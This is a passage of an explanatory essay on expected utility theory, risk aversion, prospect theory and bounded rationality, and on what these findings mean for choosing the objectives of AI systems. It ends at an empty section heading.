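# Human risk aversion and bounded rationality in the design of AI objectives

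## Expected utility and what an AI objective is

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually has an objective, a quantity that its algorithm is designed to maximize or minimize. Most often this is an average over many cases. People seldom judge an uncertain prospect by its average alone. Many are risk averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. They also choose with limited information, time and computing capacity, a condition economists call bounded rationality, and they care how benefits and losses fall on different people. This matters for AI design because people may refuse to use a system that scores well on average.

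Suppose a developer has two navigation programs for the drive to an airport. The first takes 30 minutes on 95 trips out of 100 and 130 minutes on the other five, when its route jams. It averages 35 minutes, although no single trip takes that time. The second always takes 37 minutes. A developer who ranks programs by average travel time will release the first, but a traveller whose check-in closes in an hour has good reason to prefer the second. She makes the trip only once, and avoiding a 5% chance of missing her flight matters more to her than saving two minutes on average.

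### Lotteries, losses and rewards

Decision theorists treat each program as a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, writes a lottery as L = [p₁(C₁), p₂(C₂), …, pₖ(Cₖ)], where the C's are outcomes and the p's are their probabilities, which sum to one. The expected value is the average of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities. The first program's expected value is 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 130 = 35 minutes.

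Expected utility puts in place of each outcome a number for how good that outcome is to the person choosing. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the person does A, and U(o) is its utility. If the traveller cares only about catching her flight, she can give a utility of 1 to catching it and 0 to missing it. The first program then has an expected utility of 0.95 and the second has 1. She and the developer both maximise an average, but they average different things.

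Objectives in machine learning have the same form. Naudé counts loss functions, reward functions and value functions among the AI counterparts of utility, a loss being a utility with its sign reversed. When engineers train a network to label images, they score each answer f(xᵢ) against the correct label yᵢ with a loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to shrink

(1/N) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

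This is the average loss over N training examples, and it stands in for the expected loss on images outside the training set. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, the objective is usually a sum of rewards over time, U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ), where s is the state of the environment and a is the action at each step. Training raises the expected value of that sum. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers often infer the reward function from human choices, assuming that people also approximately maximise such a sum.

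An average does not reflect how losses cluster. One loss of 100 and ninety-nine losses of zero have the same average as a hundred losses of 1. But the effect of large errors depends on which quantity the designer averages. If the loss is the square of the error, a single error of 10 adds as much to the total as a hundred errors of 1, so training strongly discourages it. A standard objective is therefore risk-neutral only in the quantity it averages. A designer who wants a more cautious system can make the loss rise more steeply for large errors and still average it, or can replace the average with a different risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number.

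### Risk aversion as a curved utility function

The idea of a curved utility function goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the richer he already is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example: a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, on sale for 9,000. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, which is more than its price, but Bernoulli thought a rich man would be sensible to buy it and a pauper would be foolish to.

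Setting utility equal to the square root of wealth reproduces the verdict. A man who has 9,000 ducats and keeps them has a utility of about 95. If he spends them all on the ticket, he has an even chance of a utility of √20,000 or zero, which gives an expected utility of about 71, so he should decline. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if he declines and an expected utility of about 1,000.5 if he buys, so he should buy. The square root is a concave function, meaning that its curve flattens as wealth grows, so a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds. Anyone who maximises the expectation of a concave utility is therefore risk averse.

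Two amounts measure how risk averse a person is. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes the premium as the most income that someone would give up to be rid of the risk. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964), the classic treatment of the premium, relates it to a local measure of risk aversion, −u″(w)/u′(w), which is the rate at which the utility curve bends at wealth w relative to its slope there.

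When the measure is the same number α at every level of wealth, the person has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, and the utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Suppose α = 0.01 per dollar and a gamble offers an even chance of $100 or nothing. The utility of $100 is 1 − e^(−1), about 0.632, and the utility of nothing is 0, so the gamble's expected utility is 0.316. The certainty equivalent c is the sure amount with the same utility. Solving 1 − e^(−0.01c) = 0.316 gives c = −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The gamble pays $50 on average, so the risk premium is about $12. The certainty equivalent and the risk premium both depend heavily on α. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gamble as a target for language models, in which an agent with this utility takes the gamble over a sure $37 and declines it for a sure $39.

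| α per dollar | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of $100 | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $48.75 | $1.25 |
| 0.01 | $37.99 | $12.01 |
| 0.1 | $6.93 | $43.07 |

CARA is convenient because a designer can predict a person's choice without knowing their wealth. If the person already owns w dollars, the factor e^(−αw) multiplies every term and cancels. But this also means that Bernoulli's rich man and pauper, given the same α, would make the same decision about the ticket, which Bernoulli denied. Another problem is that a value of α that fits small gambles can give absurd results for large ones. With α = 0.01, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of a million dollars is about $69, because the utility curve is almost flat beyond a few hundred dollars. Hardly anyone would sell that chance for $70. A designer who uses CARA therefore has to fix the range of stakes first.

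### What the axioms establish

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that preferences do not jump when probabilities change slightly, so if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B still does when each comes with the same fixed chance of getting C instead.

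By the theorem, anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function. That function assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome between them, continuity guarantees a probability p such that the person finds the outcome exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is p. For the person with α = 0.01, choosing among sums from nothing to $100, the utility of $38 is one half. Independence then allows her to replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching lottery between the best and worst outcomes, which reduces every lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. Naudé's summary of the theorem omits independence, but the replacement and the result both fail without it. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, has since written the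 proof in Lean 4, a program that checks every logical step.

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number changes no choice, so Dhoot and colleagues can write CARA utility as −e^(−αx), without the 1, and describe the same agent. Changing the relative gaps between utilities can change choices. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, rain has a probability of 0.6, and a walker assigns a utility of 5 to carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet and 10 to walking dry and unburdened. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4, although the outcomes are ranked in the same order. A designer who knows only how users rank outcomes therefore does not know what they would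 want under uncertainty.

The theorem does not show that real people satisfy the axioms, that they ought to, or that a person who fits the formula has a utility function in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that if theorists can represent someone as an expected utility maximiser, they can also represent her as having different beliefs and following a different rule of choice. The theorem also does not specify the content of the utilities, so it gives no support to maximising average money, average accuracy or average minutes saved.

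### Describing choice and prescribing it

Expected utility is both a descriptive theory of how people choose and a normative theory of how they should choose. The descriptive theory makes wrong predictions in many real situations. In the best-known examples, pairs of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people's choices violate the independence axiom. These violations alone don't refute the normative theory, since people may be choosing badly. Flaws in either theory can cause problems for an AI designer, because a system relies on the descriptive theory when it infers users' wishes from their choices, and on the normative theory when it acts for them by maximising expected utility.

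One normative defence appeals to the long run. If someone faces the same gamble many times, and each trial is independent, the law of large numbers makes her average result very likely to be close to the expected value. This argument applies far better to a company that routes a million cars than to a traveller with one flight. People choose careers, spouses and medical treatments a few times at most, and the trials are often linked, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail.

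Another defence of expected utility theory rests on its axioms. Someone with cyclical preferences would pay a little for each swap around the cycle and end where she began, only poorer, and defenders of the theory have built similar "money pump" arguments for the other axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this kind of argument fails for at least the completeness axiom. A person may have no ranking between a poor life in a democracy and a secure life without political freedom, yet she can avoid exploitation by never accepting an offer she likes less than one she has already turned down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the norm. A concave utility function covers people who dislike risk because extra money matters less and less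 to them, but not those who give the worst case extra weight for its own sake. Whether giving it that weight is a mistake remains in dispute.

Both versions of the theory assume that a person can list the outcomes, attach probabilities to them and do the sum. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the social scientist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these computations in a choice of any complexity. He proposed a kind of rationality suited to "the access to information and the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". This is bounded rationality, a phrase that first appeared in his work in 1957, according to *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024). Simon's example is a house seller who settles on $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. A later buyer might have paid $25,000, but offers arrive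 one at a time and the seller cannot compare them all. The threshold, or aspiration level, can change as offers come in, and a run of low bids may lead the seller to reduce it. Economists call this satisficing, choosing an option that is good enough without searching for the best. The airport traveller satisfices if she takes any program that always arrives within the hour, and she needs no probabilities to do it.

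### Acceptance, and the quantities a designer balances

Acceptance is people's willingness to use a system or be subject to it. Researchers can observe it in what people do, though it may be only toleration. Acceptance on reflection is the willingness that would remain once people knew how the system behaves and whom it fails, and had time to think about it. Either can exist without the other. A traveller may rely on the first program for months because she has not yet met the jam, while another may drop a sound program after one late arrival that no program could have prevented. Even if users would accept a system on reflection, it may not deserve acceptance, because some of the people who bear its risks may have no say. Behnam Taebi's *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* makes this point about technologies whose risks cross borders and generations, and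 concludes that good governance has to examine acceptance and ethical acceptability together.

A designer who wants people to accept a system, and to have good reason to, must balance efficiency, risk and fairness. Efficiency is the total or average benefit, regardless of how it is spread over cases or people. Risk is the spread of outcomes that one person faces, and fairness concerns the spread across different people. If the jams in the first program strike at random, every traveller has a 5% chance of missing her flight. If they always strike the same 5% of travellers, who live in one suburb, those residents miss every flight and everyone else runs no risk. The average is 35 minutes in both cases, so an objective that measures only average travel time gives them the same score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that expected utility theory also offers no guidance on when a society may give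 up equality for efficiency. Risk and fairness are nonetheless closely related. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes how the philosopher John Rawls derived a theory of justice from choice under uncertainty, using a "veil of ignorance" behind which nobody knows which position they will occupy.

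## How people's choices depart from expected utility

Expected utility theory allows a person to be cautious or bold with money, provided that a single utility function accounts for all her choices. The usual choices in the two pairs of gambles that Allais published in 1953 fit no utility function. The gambles are easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
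|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, according to Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a study of how AI agents should handle their users' risks. If a person who prefers A to B maximises expected utility, then

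u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

Subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

Her preference for D over C means that

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0)

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m)

The second result is the reverse of the first. The derivation does not depend on the shape of the utility curve, so making the curve steeper or flatter cannot reconcile the two results.

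The table shows where the independence axiom fails. On tickets 1 to 11, A matches C and B matches D, so the pairs differ only on tickets 12 to 100. Both gambles in a pair pay the same on those tickets, so the axiom requires people to ignore them, but people do not. In the first pair, ticket 1 is the only ticket that can leave a person with nothing. In the second, she will probably win nothing whichever gamble she picks, so one more losing ticket hardly matters.

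### Caution over a few dollars

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) offered real money instead of Allais's hypothetical millions, and found risk aversion even when only a few dollars were at stake. Their 212 subjects, mostly students at three American universities along with some business school faculty, made ten choices between two options. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher payoff was 10% in the first choice and rose by ten percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the tenth. The experimenters then picked one choice at random and paid out on it.

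Someone who cares only about average winnings chooses A, the safe option, four times and then switches to B. At a 40% chance, A averages $1.76 and B $1.60, while at 50% B averages about 18 cents more than A. The later a person switches, the more she gives up for safety. About two-thirds of the subjects chose A more than four times. Most of the others chose it exactly four times, the risk-neutral number, and a small minority chose it fewer times, which counted as risk loving.

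Raising the real payoffs twentyfold increased the share of risk-averse subjects to more than 80%. Of the 150 people who faced these larger payoffs, 84 chose more cautiously than they had at low stakes, and only 20 chose less cautiously. When the larger payoffs were hypothetical, subjects chose much as they did at low stakes, even when the sums were 90 times as large. This is a reason to doubt what people say they would do if large sums were at stake.

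Some participants also chose inconsistently, with 28 of the 212 switching back from B to A at least once in the first round. Because the low-stakes round came first, practice could have produced some of the change. Holt and Laury later collected new data without that order. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well*, a study of payment methods in experiments, lists several other experiments in which higher stakes increased caution on the same task.

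Students are a narrow group, but an earlier field experiment had similar results. Hans Binswanger, an agricultural economist, offered gambles with real payoffs to poor farmers in rural India (Holt and Laury say the farmers were in Bangladesh). According to Holt and Laury's summary of his 1980 results, most of the farmers were significantly risk averse, and they tended to become more so as the payoffs grew.

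The effect of stakes rules out two convenient utility functions. If utility is a power of the payoff, such as its square root, multiplying every payoff by 20 scales every utility equally and changes no choice. CARA utility overstates the effect of stakes. A person with α = 0.11 per dollar is only mildly cautious at the low stakes, taking the safe option in five of ten choices. At twenty times the stakes, the same person takes it in nine of ten, even when the risky option offers a 90% chance of $77 against $40. Holt and Laury fitted a hybrid function that lies between the two.

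### Rabin's calibration theorem

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that a concave utility of wealth, Bernoulli's explanation for the pauper and his ticket, fails to explain people's aversion to risk over modest sums. Suppose someone maximises expected utility, has a concave utility function, and would refuse an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at any level of wealth. She must then also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, even a billion dollars.

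Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a person's risk aversion α is the same at every wealth level, and so are her choices between bets. She refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 if α is at least about 0.00091 per dollar. If an even bet has a possible loss of L and e^(αL) is 2 or more, the average utility of the two outcomes is below her present utility however large the gain. With α = 0.00091, she therefore refuses any even bet with a possible loss of about $762 or more.

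The general proof assumes only that the curve is concave. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give an accessible version with a slightly looser bound. Refusing the bet at wealth w means that the $110 gain adds no more utility than the $100 loss removes:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Because the curve flattens as wealth rises, each of the 110 dollars gained is worth at least as much as a dollar at w + 110, and each of the 100 dollars lost is worth at most as much as a dollar at w − 100. Writing u′ for the value of one more dollar,

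110 · u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 · u′(w − 100)

The two wealth levels are $210 apart, so an extra dollar loses at least one-eleventh of its value each time the person becomes $210 richer. If she refuses the bet at every level, these losses compound, and an extra dollar is worth at most 39% as much to her once she is $2,100 richer and less than a ten-thousandth as much once she is $21,000 richer.

If an extra dollar at her current wealth is worth 1 unit of utility, the first $210 of any gain adds at most 210 to her utility, the next $210 adds at most 10/11 of that, and so on. The total never exceeds 210 × 11 = 2,310, however much she wins. The first $210 she loses lowers her utility by at least 210, the second by at least 210 × 1.1, and the third by at least 210 × 1.1². After eight steps, a loss of $1,680, the total reduction is more than 2,400, so she would refuse an even chance of losing that much,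 whatever the prize. Rabin's tighter bounds give the same result for a loss of $1,000.

Hardly anyone maximizes expected utility. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) concludes that a utility-of-wealth function with sensible implications for large stakes predicts almost no risk aversion over $10, $100 or even $1,000. But Holt and Laury's subjects were risk averse over less than $5.

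### Does anyone refuse at every wealth level?

The theorem depends on the assumption that people turn down the small bet across a wide range of wealth. Gelman (2005), a statistician who admires the paper, identifies this as the key assumption. Collins, in *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet*, also questions whether the refusal extends to all wealth levels. A student who declines to risk $100 might readily accept the same bet later as a well-paid surgeon.

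Expected utility theory still predicts extreme risk aversion if we assume that a person refuses a small bet only below some level of wealth. Suppose a risk-averse person refuses to risk $100 for $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, and we know nothing else about her. Rabin calculates that at $340,000 she will refuse to risk $4,000 for $635,670. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* gives an example with a much lower ceiling. Neville turns down an even bet to lose $50 or gain $55 unless he has at least $20,000, so at $15,000 he must refuse to risk $1,500 for $150,000. One reader replied that Neville would accept the small bet if he saw the choice as $15,000 for sure against an even chance of $14,950 or $15,055. That may well be true, but it would mean that his choice depends on how the bet is presented, which should not happen in a theory based on total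 wealth.

In *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) argue that nobody refuses small bets at all the wealth levels the paradoxes assume. Refusing a given bet over a range of wealth implies a minimum degree of risk aversion, and they argue that the paradoxes arise only when this minimum is higher than the values economists measure. Some evidence suggests that rich people do still refuse such bets. *Anomalies in expected utility theory* (Collins) reports that 71% of a bank's private wealth clients, with median wealth above $10 million, turned down a favourable bet.

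But rich and poor people may have different utility functions, so testing the premise requires changing one person's wealth and observing her choices. In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) did this with 590 undergraduates, who each made 28 choices between a sure sum and a gamble that paid slightly more on average. One choice was between a sure $15 and an even chance of $7 or $25. Another offered the same $8 loss or $10 gain around a sure $135. The estimated probability of taking the sure sum fell from 68% at $15 to 33% at $135, and the students became roughly risk neutral at about $60. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the premise is false for this population and make no claim about others.

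Their result removes the premise, but the utility of wealth still seems unlikely to explain the students' choices. The students had different amounts of money in the bank. For a wealth curve to explain their choices, each student's curve would have to bend sharply over the next few dozen dollars and then straighten out, however much money she started with. They were probably judging the $8 against the sum on the screen instead.

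Cox and Sadiraj instead reply that the axioms of expected utility do not require outcomes to be levels of total wealth, so a theorist may apply the utility function to gains and losses. They construct a utility function for income under which a person refuses the $100/$110 bet but accepts an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $3,412. This keeps the axioms but abandons the idea that only a person's final wealth matters, which prospect theory also abandons.

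### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. In their model a person judges each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what she has now. A value function v replaces utility. With the median estimates from 1992 it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent makes the curve concave for gains and convex for losses, so the difference between $100 and $200 feels larger than the difference between $1,100 and $1,200, whether the money is gained or lost. The multiplier 2.25, usually written λ, measures loss aversion. A loss of $100 takes away 2.25 times as much value as a gain of $100 adds.

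A weighting function also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The 1992 estimates of γ are 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. People with these values overweight small chances and underweight moderate and large ones. For gains, a 1% chance has a weight of about 0.055 and a 99% chance has a weight of about 0.91. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is the function's value at the chance of winning at least that amount minus its value at the chance of winning more.

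For the even bet to lose $100 or gain $110, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The gain has a value of 110^0.88, or 62.58.
2. The loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −2.25 × 57.54, or −129.47.
3. An even chance has a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss.
4. The bet is worth 0.421 × 62.58 − 0.454 × 129.47, which is about −32.

Refusing is worth zero, so the person refuses. This is due almost entirely to loss aversion, since with λ = 1 the total would be just above zero. The absurd result for large stakes also disappears. With the same parameters, a person will risk losing $1,000 on a 50-50 bet once the gain exceeds about $2,740, whereas Rabin's expected utility maximiser would refuse however large the gain.

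Rabin favours loss aversion as the explanation, combined with people's habit of judging each risk in isolation. His example comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose colleague turned down a bet with equal chances of losing $100 and gaining $200. A hundred such bets yield $5,000 on average, with a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. Someone who is loss averse might refuse a single bet but accept the hundred together. She might also refuse all hundred if they came one a day, because she would judge each one separately.

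Probability weighting matters more when the danger is rare. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, a paper on human misperception and AI safety, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) describe a 1% risk of losing 1,000 that can be insured against for 15. They expect most people to buy the insurance, even though the average loss without it is only 10. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts this choice, because the premium has a value of about −24 and the uninsured risk about −39.

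The two functions seem to describe errors. A person who gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5% seems to be misjudging it, and one who changes her mind when the same money reaches her in a different form seems confused. If these are mistakes, an AI system that copied people's choices would repeat them.

### Caution without a mistake

The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that some departures from expected utility are not mistakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one. They agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain to get one at the dull one. Nate takes the chance and Kate does not. They have the same desires and beliefs, but Kate cares more about how badly the evening could go.

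Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility gives this attitude its own place in the formula. List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Its value is then

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)]

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n, and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The person starts from the utility of the worst outcome, which she is sure of at least, and adds each possible improvement after weighting it by r. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. She still believes that the chance is one half. Suppose the dull dinner is worth 1 to Kate, the good one 2.5 and no dinner nothing. With r(p) = p² the fashionable restaurant is worth 0.25 × 2.5, or 0.625, and she books the dull one.

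The same r permits the Allais choices. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2.

- A is worth 1.
- B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901.
- C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

She prefers A to B and D to C, as most people do. With r(p) = p², she has these preferences whenever $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to her as $1 million. Buchak's formula can also explain the small bet without loss aversion. With the same r, someone who values every dollar equally refuses to risk $100 to gain $110, but will risk $1,000 if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

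Defenders of expected utility can answer that the table of tickets leaves something out. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention the objection that Kate values reliability and that her utilities should reflect this. In the Allais case, defenders can say that going home with nothing after a 99% chance of a fortune is a worse outcome than going home with nothing when that was always likely. If the two zeros are different outcomes, the two inequalities no longer contradict each other.

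We can calculate how much disappointment this reply has to assume. Let d be the extra disappointment of winning nothing in gamble B, measured in units of the utility of $1 million. Preferring A to B then requires 0.11 > 0.10u($5m) − 0.01d. If $5 million is worth twice as much to the person as $1 million, d has to exceed 9, so she must dread that disappointment more than nine times as much as she would value the million. The required d is believable only if the extra $4 million means very little to her. For example, if the utility of $5 million is 1.15, d has to be just over 0.5.

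Regret explains these choices less well than disappointment does. If the same draw settles every gamble, a person who chose D and drew ticket 1 learns that C would have made her a millionaire, just as a person who chose B learns it about A. The same regret lowers the utility of winning nothing by the same amount in both cases, so the choices again contradict expected utility theory. Also, a theorist who may redescribe outcomes freely can make the theory fit any choices, and it then predicts nothing. A theorist who appeals to disappointment therefore needs independent evidence that people feel it and that it is as strong as the choices require.

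Buchak's theory has its own drawback when choices come in sequence. Suppose the person above will receive $1 million if the draw is one of tickets 12 to 100. If it is one of the other eleven, she can choose between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she wants to commit to the sure million, since that plan amounts to A and the alternative amounts to B. But if one of the eleven tickets comes up, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the sure million, so she now wants to gamble. She would pay a small fee at the start to remove the later choice, which an expected utility maximiser would never do.

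Critics take this as a sign of irrationality, but a defender of Buchak can say that a sensible person makes a plan and keeps to it. Wanting to commit in advance is not irrational in itself, since people lock away savings for similar reasons. If someone values $5 million much more than $1 million, risk weighting explains their Allais choices more credibly than disappointment does. That doesn't make every cautious choice reasonable. Someone who would switch to B after seeing the ticket table was probably making a mistake, while someone who studied the table and kept to A and D may not have been.

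### How well the findings hold up

The basic patterns are much more consistent across studies than the estimates of loss aversion. A multinational replication in 2020 reproduced most of the choices that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979, although the effects were often weaker. Meta-analyses have generally put average loss aversion below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. How much a lower value matters depends on the bet. The table changes only the loss-aversion parameter, λ, and keeps the other parameters at their 1992 values.

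| Loss aversion (λ) | Value of lose $100 / gain $110 | Value of lose $100 / gain $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | 18 |
| 1.3 | −8 | 11 |
| 2 | −26 | −8 |
| 2.25 | −32 | −14 |

Even slight loss aversion is enough to make a person refuse Rabin's bet. Samuelson's bet is more favorable, so the model predicts refusal only if the loss-aversion coefficient λ is above about 1.7. A designer who assumed that λ is 2.25 for everyone could build a system that turns down risks many of its users would want to take.

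The 1992 formulas also fit some of the other evidence badly. For gains, the value function is a power of the payoff, so multiplying all the stakes by 20 should leave choices unchanged, but Holt and Laury found that choices changed. With the median parameters, the formulas also wrongly predict that people will choose B in the first Allais choice, because they make B worth about one and a half times as much as A. The weighting function could produce the usual pattern only if $5 million were worth at most about 1.5 times as much as $1 million, but the 1992 exponent makes it worth four times as much. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that exponent from gambles over modest sums, and it does not extend to millions.

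Loss aversion does not fully solve Rabin's problem either. Cox and Sadiraj show that if people displayed a different pattern of small-stakes caution, in gambles where nobody can lose anything, prospect theory and any other theory with a concave value for gains would lead to equally absurd conclusions. They leave open whether people show that pattern. In all these models, cautious choices also reflect an attitude to risk, but some of the caution may come from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth.

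## How far limited calculation explains cautious choices

Suppose a user of a financial assistant turns down a 90% chance of $25 and takes a sure $19. The gamble pays $22.50 on average, $3.50 more than she accepted. If she dislikes the one-in-ten chance of getting nothing, an assistant acting for her should take the $19 too. If she misjudged what the gamble is worth, the assistant could help by working it out for her. Her choice fits both explanations. The assistant will copy users' errors if its designer treats all caution as preference, but it will push people into risks they don't want if the designer treats all caution as error.

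### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking people to value payments that look like gambles but carry no risk. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one case, 90 boxes hold $25 and ten hold nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In the version Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter pays the average of all 100 boxes, which is always $22.50. Attitudes to risk don't affect the mirror's value, so anyone who prefers a sure $19 to it loses $3.50.

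In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Ten lotteries offered a gain or a loss of $25, with probabilities from 10% to 90%. Participants went down a list of sure amounts, rising in $1 steps, and marked where they began to prefer the money to the boxes. The other two measured loss aversion. Half the boxes held a loss of $10 or $15, and participants marked how large the gain in the other half had to be before they would accept.

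With the lotteries, people behaved much as prospect theory predicts. They were cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses, and bold about unlikely gains and likely losses. They did almost the same with the mirrors, which carried no risk. This fourfold pattern was on average 97% as strong with the mirrors as with the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. Someone who shows "loss aversion" in a mirror is refusing free money. For example, a mirror with fifty boxes of −$10 and fifty of $14 pays a sure $2, but someone who holds out for $16 in the gain boxes turns it down.

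Participants whose valuations were furthest from the correct value of the mirrors also tended to be furthest from the average value of the lotteries. The correlation was 0.62 for errors in the direction of the pattern. Just 14% of participants showed the pattern only when there was risk.

Difficult arithmetic does not seem to cause the pattern. The results barely changed when Oprea used four boxes instead of 100 and, in some tasks, $20 prizes instead of $25. He suspects that people avoid the effort of even setting up the problem and settle for a rough impression. The pattern tended to be more severe when people decided quickly, answered repeated questions inconsistently or scored low on a short reasoning test. Replacing the price lists with another standard method of eliciting values changed people's answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

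Oprea concludes that people's valuations of lotteries are an unreliable guide to their preferences about risk, not that they have no such preferences. He also concludes that policy should not accommodate patterns such as loss aversion. A designer who agreed would build a system that ignores much of the caution in its users' choices.

### Did the participants understand the task?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues replied in 2025 with a comment that borrows Oprea's title, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. Before the valuations, participants had answered multiple-choice questions about how the boxes paid, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

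On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21% of participants in Oprea's studies gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Some people probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered more or less at random, and Simonsohn points out that random answers resemble the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks a row at random from a list running from $0 to $25 gives an average value of $12.50, which is far above the $2.50 that a 10% chance of $25 is worth and far below the $22.50 that a 90% chance is worth. A revised abstract that Wu (2025) posted in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* adds that the same noise can produce the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, since careless people answer both kinds of question carelessly.

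Oprea answers in his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) that the result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors in the questions, mean valuations of the mirrors still depart from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, in every task that measures the pattern. About three-quarters of all departures go in that direction. Valuations of lotteries and mirrors also remain correlated in this group. He adds that the questions were meant to teach the payment rule, and that people made far fewer mistakes by the end of them.

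The reply shows that the error-free group still made lopsided mistakes, but not what caused them. Random answers move the mean more than the median, and they are also lopsided, because nine out of ten random picks between $0 and $25 fall below $22.50. Researchers needed to know what each person believed about a task when choosing, so that they could distinguish a shortcut people use on all gambles from confusion about these particular boxes.

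### What happens when people know there is no risk

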